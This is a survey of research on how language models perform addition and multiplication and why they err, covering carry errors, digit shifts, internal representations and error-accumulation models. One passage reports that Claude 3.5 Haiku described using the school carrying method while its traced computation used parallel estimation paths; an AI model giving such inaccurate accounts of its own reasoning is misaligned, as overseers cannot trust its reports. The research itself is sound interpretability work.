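Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic by combining many crude rules rather than by using a single method. In their account, each rule belongs to one or more neurons. When a model answers 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond because the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Each rule adds a little to the scores of some answers, directly or through later layers, and 158 gets the highest total. They call this a "bag of heuristics", which is between memorizing every answer and following a general procedure.

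Researchers studied all four basic arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. In the 8B version, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for nearly all of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons fitted a type of rule the researchers had defined.

The researchers first switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell by less on other problems. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched individual problems, which reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. Both results are consistent with many rules contributing to each answer.

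According to the heuristics account, waves are only part of a larger mechanism, and Zhou and colleagues had specially trained their model to add. The second point doesn't apply to Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used models without such training. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

In a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, do most of the layer's adding. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A single neuron in the period-5 group looks like a heuristic because it responds to numbers with certain remainders when divided by 5, but the group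 as a whole produces an angle that gives the remainder of the sum, like the hand of a clock.

The model also uses the same neurons for problems that aren't written as sums. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Rules tied to particular sums would be unlikely to transfer like this, so I count this as evidence for a fairly general method, at least in this model.

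It doesn't show that the method would work for numbers of any length, as column-by-column addition would, because both sides have tested only small numbers.

| Work | Models | Numbers | Main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, trained on addition | Up to 260 | Filtering out waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 99 | Replacing activations with a fitted helix |
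| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and 70B | Up to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B | Switching off neurons by type of rule |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 100 | Switching off 28 neurons; swapping activations between sums and dates or times |

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, computes 36 + 59. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs from units that are easier to interpret than neurons, traced the connections between those units, and checked the result by intervening in the original model.

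Claude added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. Another handled only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining a result near 92 with a last digit of 5 gave 95.

When the researchers suppressed the units for "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't perfect, since suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Still, the results show that the last digit can be wrong while the rough size stays right.

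The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the standard school method, but the trace did not show it. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to models learning to describe arithmetic from explanations in their training text, but learning to do it separately. A model's explanation after a one-step answer is therefore poor evidence of how it reached that answer. Working written before the answer is different because it can affect the result.

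### The errors these accounts predict

If a model estimates size and last digit separately, it can get either one wrong without the other. A bad estimate of size should make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10, so in the delay table, 30 + 27 might come out as 47 or 67. A wrong last digit should make the answer wrong by a few units, so the same sum might come out as 56 or 58. For the same reason, a model could get a product wrong but its parity right.

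Wrong sums from older models are indeed often off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this in 93% of GPT-J's wrong sums, 73% of those from Microsoft's Phi-2, and all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could see only the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so for those two models the match with the theory is suggestive at best.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to addition problems were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They point to the last stage, where the model turns the helix into scores for possible answers. The scores peak at every tenth number, so when 57 scores highest, 47 and 67 come next. Scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, so 47 usually scores higher than 67. The researchers also tested whether the model was forgetting to carry, as when someone adds 27 and 18 and gets 35. That would have made answers that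 were 10 too low more common in sums that needed a carry, but they were not.

Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that Llama-3-8B didn't fail for lack of relevant rules. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A model can also compute the right sum and then fail to use it. On questions about months that Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, Feucht and colleagues still recovered the correct sum from its activations in 63% of tests.

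### Longer numbers and reasoning models

The findings above concern sums whose answer fits in one token, and the mistakes may differ when a model writes one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model's noisy estimate of the carry often makes a digit wrong by one, even though a probe can sometimes still read the correct digit from the model's activations.

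Current models make fewer addition errors than GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. The frontier models that Kreitner and colleagues tested in 2025 added numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly. Current models may well have the same features as GPT-J, since Fu and colleagues found usable remainders in the number representations of models as large as 671 billion parameters. But they didn't test whether the largest models use those remainders to add.

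A reasoning model can also split a long sum into short ones, such as 7 + 8, and write down each result. It may still use something like the clock to compute each short sum. Even Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gets these short sums right, and a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to correct mistakes. None of these experiments followed a model through such a chain, so they provide little evidence of how often an error in one step carries through to the final answer.

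## Errors in addition: shifted digits and wrong carries

When a sum is too long for one token, a model writes it in pieces from left to right. It has to match each digit of one number with the digit in the same place in the other, and predict whether columns it hasn't reached yet will carry a 1. Bie and colleagues found that mistakes in these two tasks explain most of the errors that leading models of 2025 made in long addition.

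### Sums of up to 100 digits

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, 10,000 sums in total. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer.", with the two numbers in place of A and B. They tried other wordings, but none made the models much more accurate. Six models did the test without code: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did it with code.

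The scoring was lenient. A program removed commas from the reply, picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and marked the reply correct if that string matched the sum exactly. If the sum was 1234, a reply that gave 1234 first but 9999 as its final answer would still count as correct. Formatting therefore probably explains few of the errors, although an answer with a space inside the number was marked wrong.

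Without code, all six models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Bie and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings. A reasoning model told to write just the answer can still use a hidden chain of thought, so it is unclear how much reasoning preceded each answer.

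### Shifted digits

Someone adding on paper begins by writing units under units and tens under tens. A misalignment error is an addition done as if one operand had been shifted by one or more digits. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011. If the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes

5555550 + 123456 = 5679006.

To detect such errors, the researchers compared the first six digits of each wrong answer with the sums produced by shifting either number by up to 10 places. In this example, a wrong answer starting with 567900 would count as a misalignment error. They didn't require the remaining digits to match, because models tend to make further mistakes after the first one. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, so very few of the matches should be coincidences.

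The size of the shift seems to depend on how many digits a token holds, with the most common shift equal to one full token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one.

GPT-5, which also groups digits in threes from the left, was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three. At other lengths, the last token holds only one or two digits, which changes the place value of the tokens before it. In 123456789, the token 123 stands for 123 million, as it would when written with commas. In 1234567, the same token stands for 1,230,000, so it counts ten-thousands rather than thousands or millions. A model could plausibly get the place value wrong more easily in the second case.

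Bie and colleagues infer the role of tokens from patterns like this one, but they didn't change any model's tokenizer. They found that the rate of misalignment errors varied with length in a three-digit cycle for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. (Anthropic doesn't describe Claude's tokenizer in their sources, but the token count for a number rises by one for every three digits.) The models with single-digit tokens showed no such cycle.

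Models that split numbers into single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help, perhaps because there are fewer of them to line up. Tokens of unequal length could cancel part of that benefit. The models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in errors comes from how they split numbers.

### Wrong carries

A close carry occurs when a column sums to 9 or 10, counting any 1 carried into it, which is just below or just at the threshold for carrying a 1 to the next column. In 10 + 19, the units sum to 9, so nothing is carried and the answer is 29. A model that carries anyway writes 39. In 11 + 19, the units sum to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with a 2 instead of a 3.

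To classify an answer, the researchers found the first wrong digit from the left. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was 1 too high and the column to its right summed to 9, or if it was 1 too low and that column summed to 10. In random sums of two long numbers, about 9.5% of the columns add up to 9 and about as many add up to 10, so if digits that are wrong by one occurred in random places, only about one in ten would pass this test. In the models' answers, these two combinations were far more common than any other.

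| Model | Digits per token | Errors that are shifts or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were shifts. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers matched only the close-carry pattern, 8,081 matched only the shift pattern, and 543 matched both. A reader who compares the answer with a rough estimate is more likely to notice a shift, which can change nearly every digit, than a wrong carry, which often changes only one or two.

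More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither pattern. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. Close-carry errors occurred largely independently of one another, which is one reason longer sums fail more often.

### Carry potential

Wen and colleagues propose a noisy quantization model to explain wrong carries. They assume that a language model estimates the carry on a continuous scale and then rounds down to a whole number, so the carry is wrong when the estimate lands on the wrong side of a whole number.

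The quantity being estimated is the carry potential, the value of all columns to the right of a digit, written as a decimal. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then the potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

These column sums leave out carries because the columns further to the right already account for them. The integer part of Φ is the true carry.

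In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units digits to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which means a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, the carry makes it 6, and the full sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues suppose that the language model works with Φ + ε instead of Φ, where ε is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

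P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance of falling below the whole number underneath Φ, which loses a carry. The second is the chance of reaching the whole number above it, which adds one.

With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so an error is almost impossible. But in 130 + 251 + 121, the tens add up to 10 and the units to 2, which gives a potential of 1.02. This is only 0.4 standard deviations above 1, so the chance of an error is about 34%. The correct sum is 502, and a model that drops the carry would start its answer with a 4.

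The noise represents errors in the estimate that vary from one sum to another. It doesn't come from sampling, because Wen and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0.

### Testing the model on Qwen3-4B

The main experiment tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model with single-digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The researchers began the model's reply with the sum and an equals sign, so it had to give the answer without any working. They also stopped each reply at the first wrong digit, so no error could result from an earlier one.

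Of 705 wrong digits examined at the fifth position, 657 were off by exactly one, as expected from a carry that is too high or too low by 1. Across all positions, errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The formula fitted these error rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.80 and an estimated σ of about 0.05. The first and last digits of the sum followed the pattern less closely.

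Other evidence points to the carry as the main source of error. In an experiment that used probes to correct answers, 96.0% of digits were correct when researchers supplied the true carry, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum.

The noise grew quickly with the number of operands. The fitted σ rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The following table applies the formula to these values.

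| Carry potential | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 34% | 43% | 47% |
| 1.10 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.25 | Almost 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 1.50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

When adding three numbers, the model risks a wrong carry only if the potential is very close to a whole number. With five, it would get about one carry in twenty wrong even in the safest case. People often ask chatbots to total much longer lists, but a model that adds the entries one at a time in a chain of thought never has to add more than two numbers at once.

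Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers showed the same pattern, with an R² of about 0.7. All three models use single-digit tokens. Wen and colleagues think models with longer tokens may work similarly, but they haven't tested this.

### Can researchers control the carry?

If a model uses the carry potential, changing it inside the model should change the digit the model writes. Wen and colleagues tested this on columns where the digits sum to a number ending in 3, so a carry of 1 gives a 4 and a carry of 2 gives a 5. They found the direction in the last layer's activations that leads from the carry-1 group to the carry-2 group, and shifted individual activations both ways along it.

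As predicted, the model's digit was easier to change when the sum's potential was close to the threshold. Two sums that the model had got right, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed a push of about 0.5 before the digit changed. A sum with a potential of 1.96 switched from an incorrect 5 to the correct 4 with a push of only 0.1. Another, with a potential of 2.00, switched from an incorrect 4 to 5 at about 0.3.

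This evidence is limited because the two groups differ in the digit that the model writes as well as in the carry. The direction between them may therefore only represent the change from "write 4" to "write 5". Pushing along such a direction in the last layer would change the digit whether or not the model had used a carry potential to choose it. The result is also based on only four representative sums.

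Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had much less success controlling the carry in Olmo-3-7B, another small open model. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but steering along the directions the probes found didn't change the carries correctly. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries in one column and swapped the part of the activations that seemed to encode the carry. In the fully trained model, this produced the expected answer in only 12.5% of cases. Replacing all the activations at selected positions in one layer never produced it.

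The two tests aren't directly comparable. Dalton's was stricter, since the right digit had to change and all the others had to stay the same, and Olmo wrote out its working. The failure may also mean the interventions were in the wrong place. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the idea that one direction in the activations controls the carry. The good fit between potentials and error rates doesn't depend on that idea.

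### Close carries lie nearest the threshold

Carry potential may also explain why the errors that Bie and colleagues found cluster around 9 and 10. Multiplying the potential by 10 and rounding down gives the total of the next column to the right, including the carry it receives. A total of 9 therefore means a potential from 0.9 up to 1, and a total of 10 means a potential from 1 up to 1.1. When a model adds two numbers, the carry is either 0 or 1, so the only threshold is a potential of 1, and close carries are the cases within 0.1 of it.

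With σ = 0.05 and random digits, the formula implies that about 98% of wrong carries would be close carries, although only 19% of columns have one. That agrees with the clustering in the larger models' answers. But the link is an inference, because Wen and colleagues fitted their formula to small models adding three numbers, while Bie and colleagues tested much larger models adding two. The value of σ for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 is unknown and may well be smaller.

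Researchers could test this inference by comparing error rates at potentials of 0.91 and 0.99. Bie and colleagues count both in the same class because both belong to columns that sum to 9. Under the noisy quantization model with σ = 0.05, however, the chance of a wrong carry is about 4% at 0.91 and 42% at 0.99. If large models make equally many errors in both cases, the noisy quantization model doesn't describe them well.

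By the same reasoning, the sum from the delay table, 12 + 18 + 27, is easy. The units add up to 17, so the potential at the tens digit is 1.7, which is far enough from 2 that a model with this much noise almost always gets the carry right.

### How far ahead a model looks

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) offers a simpler explanation of the same difficulty, proposing that a model looks only one column ahead when it writes a digit. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and makes the first digit of the answer 4. A model that looked only at the tens would have to guess between 3 and 4.

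The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and two versions of Gemma 2, all of which write one digit per token. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, probes could read that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. The probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

They then compared five kinds of sum, with 100 examples of each. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was correct.

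| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| More than 9 | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

All three models did worse when the tens digits added up to 9, as the account predicts, but better than a strict one-column lookahead allows. If a model had no information about the units, predicting a carry more often would raise its accuracy on sums with a carry and lower its accuracy on sums without one by the same amount, so the two accuracies would add up to about 100%. The measured accuracies add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, so some information about the units must be reaching the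 first digit. A noisy estimate of the carry potential fits these results better than a lookahead that stops completely after one column.

Baeumel and colleagues also predict how accuracy falls as more numbers are added. With two numbers, the carry from the units is at most 1, so only a column sum of 9 is ambiguous. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so sums of 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29 are all ambiguous. The predicted accuracy for the first digit is 97.4% with two numbers, 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven. Measured accuracy mostly followed this decline, but was lower than predicted when many numbers were added.

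These predictions are approximate because they treat every possible column sum as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in 10, not one time in 19, and using the correct frequency would lower the prediction for two numbers to 95%. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of these first digits right, so the prediction isn't an upper limit for that model.

Models whose tokens hold several digits still make carry errors, but on longer numbers. Llama 3 can write a three-digit answer as one token, and the 8B version handled sums like 246 + 155 almost perfectly. The researchers therefore gave the Llama models six-digit numbers, which take two tokens. In 111382 + 111634, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and reaches the thousands digit, which is in the answer's first token. On sums of this kind, Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right only 48% of the time, compared with 67% when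 the carry started in the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry.

An intervention on Gemma-2-9B supports the idea that the next column supplies the carry. While the model computed 347 + 231, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons associated with the tens digit with those from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of a 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of a 6 rose by 48.8. This is better evidence that the model was using a carry than the steering test on Qwen3-4B, because it changed neurons linked to the tens digit while the model was writing the hundreds digit.

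### Long runs of nines

Sums are hardest for a model that writes from left to right when several columns in a row add up to 9. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the operands. At the leading column of the operands, the potentials for the two sums are 0.9999 and 1, and even very slight noise would blur the difference.

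One experiment suggests that poor training isn't the only reason language models struggle with addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write new addition components directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, without training. When answering directly, the unmodified 1.5B version got at most 2% of sums right for numbers of 17 or more digits. With the new components, both models correctly added every test pair of up to 30 digits. But according to the agent's own reports, the components can still fail when five to eight columns in a row each sum to 9.

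Random test numbers seldom reveal this weakness, because the chance that five given columns all add up to 9 is 1 in 100,000. A perfect score on random sums therefore doesn't prove that a model adds correctly. Runs of columns that add up to 9 may be more common in sums of prices, such as 49.99 plus 0.01, than in sums of random numbers.

### Models of late 2026

A model can avoid the lookahead problem by working from right to left in a chain of thought, because it then computes each carry before using it. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested recent models on long sums with reasoning set to high, apparently without code. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 at each length.

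| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The three leading commercial models in the test made no errors on sums of up to 100 digits, the full range in which the 2025 models had often failed. The test used only 20 sums per length, and 60 correct answers out of 60 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone, because Mohsenvand asked for high reasoning effort and Bie and colleagues don't say what setting they used.

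Many of the failures in the table are missing answers rather than wrong ones. Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens per sum, and Qwen3.5-27B ran out in 93 of its 99 failures on sums and products. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their wrong answers looked just like their correct ones, so a user would have had no warning of the error.

Mohsenvand reports that wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits, but doesn't sort these errors into shifts and wrong carries. A single wrong digit would fit a wrong carry, and hundreds of wrong digits would fit a shift or an omitted digit, but confirming either would require examining the answers themselves.

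## Errors in multiplication, and why long calculations fail more often

Multiplication is harder than addition because most columns of a product combine several smaller products. In 47 × 86, the units come from 7 × 6 = 42, which leaves a 2 and carries a 4. The tens come from 4 × 6 and 7 × 8, which add up to 80, or 84 with the carry. The hundreds come from 4 × 8 = 32, or 40 with the 8 carried from the tens, so the answer is 4042. With longer numbers, the middle columns combine the most products. When two five-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column combines five products, while the units column has only one.

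Song and colleagues report in their survey that models have particular trouble with the middle digits when multiplying. A chain of thought helps because the model can write down the smaller products before adding them. This is probably why the models Kreitner and colleagues tested needed long reasoning to multiply well.

### First digits and last digits

The last digit of a product should be the easiest to compute, since it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. The first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives the example of 31622776601683793319, whose square starts with a 9, while the square of the next whole number starts with a 1.

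Yet the three models tested, Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B, did much better on the first digit than on the last. These are small open models from 2023, and they had to answer without intermediate steps after seeing two solved examples. The researchers ran each problem repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 99% and the correct last digit only 22%. For Llama 2-13B, the figures were 86% and 13%. Each average covers only ten problems.

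A rough estimate is often enough to get the first digit of a product right. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which starts with a 2, like the exact answer, 232,064. Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably do something like this internally. That would match other researchers' finding that models make a separate estimate of the answer's size when they add numbers.

The last digit is more puzzling because calculating it doesn't require the digits before it. Yet when the researchers supplied all of those digits correctly, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 22% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 13% to 43% for Llama 2-13B. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's activations differ when the text so far contains a mistake, and that this makes further mistakes more likely. Another, simpler reason may be that a model can get the answer's length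 wrong and stop too early, even if it could have calculated the last digit. For the last digit of 592 × 392, the most common output from both Llama models was the marker that ends the answer.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

Since long multiplication ends in an addition, the noisy carries that explain many addition errors might also explain multiplication errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?* with five small open models and 16,991 products, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to write the answer immediately after the equals sign, and the software always chose the most probable token.

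The noisy carry model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit products. The best version of the formula had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than simply using their average would. Qwen3.5-2B got products with more carries wrong more often, but its errors didn't cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The potential is also much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99, whereas it stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers.

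Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, 92.7% had the right parity, meaning they were even when the correct digit was even and odd when it was odd. Random guesses among the nine wrong digits would have the right parity only four times in nine, or 44.4% of the time. A digit that is off by one always has the wrong parity, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off by one. By contrast, in the ten-digit sums that Wen and colleagues gave to Qwen3-4B, the great majority of wrong digits were off by one.

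| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma showed no such effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be so inaccurate that their wrong digits are close to guesses. But when Qwen3.5-2B multiplied three-digit numbers, it got only 26.5% of the products right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity, so low accuracy alone doesn't remove the effect. Tokenization could also explain the difference, since Llama groups up to three digits into one token, but separating the digits with spaces didn't produce the effect either. So far, the effect seems specific to some Qwen models.

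The researchers think that these models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which would fit the waves of period 2 found in earlier work on addition. However, knowing that the whole product is even wouldn't tell a model whether the tens digit is even, since 4042 and 4052 are both even but only 4042 has an even tens digit. The remainder after division by 4 would help, because it is 2 for 4042 and 0 for 4052. A model could get this remainder from the remainders of the two factors, without working out any carries, but nobody has yet checked whether these models do this.

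In the highest columns, the errors look more like those in addition. Wrong digits were off by one 64% of the time in the ten-thousands column and 85% of the time in the hundred-thousands column, which only the largest products reach. Qwen3.5-2B's answers also tended to be about the right size, with an average relative error of 1.1%, so a rough size check would miss most such mistakes.

### Many small risks

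Long products and long sums have more steps than short ones, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer. The simplest account treats the steps as independent risks. If a calculation has n risky steps and each fails with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 15, this is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. With 30 steps it falls to 55%.

Bie and colleagues tested this on close carries, the borderline columns where the leading models of 2025 often went wrong. They used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. Because they chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, they had to test the formula against something else, the position of the first mistake. If the risks are independent, a model gets exactly i close carries right before its first failure with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ.

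The observed positions were often close to this prediction. Gemma 3 27B matched it best. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, probably because they are generally more accurate on the final digits. The test left out sums that failed for other reasons, such as shifted digits, so it supports the idea that each close carry adds an independent risk of error, but does not show whether this holds for other kinds of error.

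### Errors that build up

The independent-risk formula assumes that each step has the same risk of error whether the calculation is short or long. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that the risk per step grows with length, because a longer text creates more opportunities for small errors in attention.

When a model adds two numbers, each step requires only two digits and a carry. Ideally, attention would give all the other tokens a weight of zero. In practice they get a little weight, and each adds a small error to the model's activations. With more tokens, these errors can add up to a larger total. The model still writes the right token as long as the total error is small, because that token still has the highest score. Once the error passes a threshold, a wrong token has the highest score and the model writes it instead.

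To turn this into a formula, the two researchers take the largest error that arises while the model writes its answer. They suppose that it can point in q independent directions, where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. The error in each direction, E₁ to E_q, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. If τ is the threshold, the answer is right when

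E₁² + … + E_q² < τ².

The probability of this depends on σ and τ only through their ratio, so the researchers combine them into a noise rate, r = qσ²/τ². The accuracy is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y.

The case q = 2 is much simpler, because the sum of two such squares follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the sum stays below τ² is 1 − exp(−τ²/(2σ²c²)), and since r = 2σ²/τ², this becomes

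a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table applies this to r = 0.0001. For comparison, it shows the independent-risk formula with one risk per unit of length and p = 0.46%, chosen so that the two agree at a length of 100.

| Length | Independent risks | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

If each step has an independent risk of error, accuracy starts to fall as soon as calculations get longer. When errors build up from step to step, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly, so a user who tried only short calculations would have no warning.

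At very great lengths the order reverses. Accuracy under the independent-risk formula shrinks by a constant factor for each added step, whereas under the Raju-Netrapalli formula it eventually falls in proportion to c to the power −q. With q = 2, doubling the length then cuts accuracy to about a quarter. (One sentence in the paper gives the power as −2q when errors grow in proportion to length, but this appears to be a slip, because it contradicts the paper's own formula.)

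### Two hundred thousand prompts

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. They used about 200,000 prompts and eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it
- choosing the non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum
- writing out moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
- ordinary addition
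- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of increasing length

The formula described most of the results well, but it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. The fitted values of r can also be used to compare tasks. When c equals 1/√r, the formula gives an accuracy of roughly 60% for the cases below.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
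|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 items | 66 items | 141 items |
| Tower of Hanoi | 62 moves | 34 moves | 115 moves |
| Ordinary addition | 16 digits | 16 digits | Formula fails |
| Multiplying by 7869 | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |

Models start making errors in multiplication with much shorter numbers than in addition, as expected, since multiplication takes more steps. The figures for addition are surprisingly low, because Kreitner and colleagues found that frontier models of the same year added 15-digit numbers well, though those models may have used hidden tools.

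Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition didn't follow the formula. It varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. To test this, they wrote a prompt that never mentioned addition but told the model to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair the digits, add each pair, pass on the carries, reverse the result and join it up. With this fixed method, Pro's accuracy followed the formula too. That supports their explanation, although they didn't observe the model switching methods in the original test.

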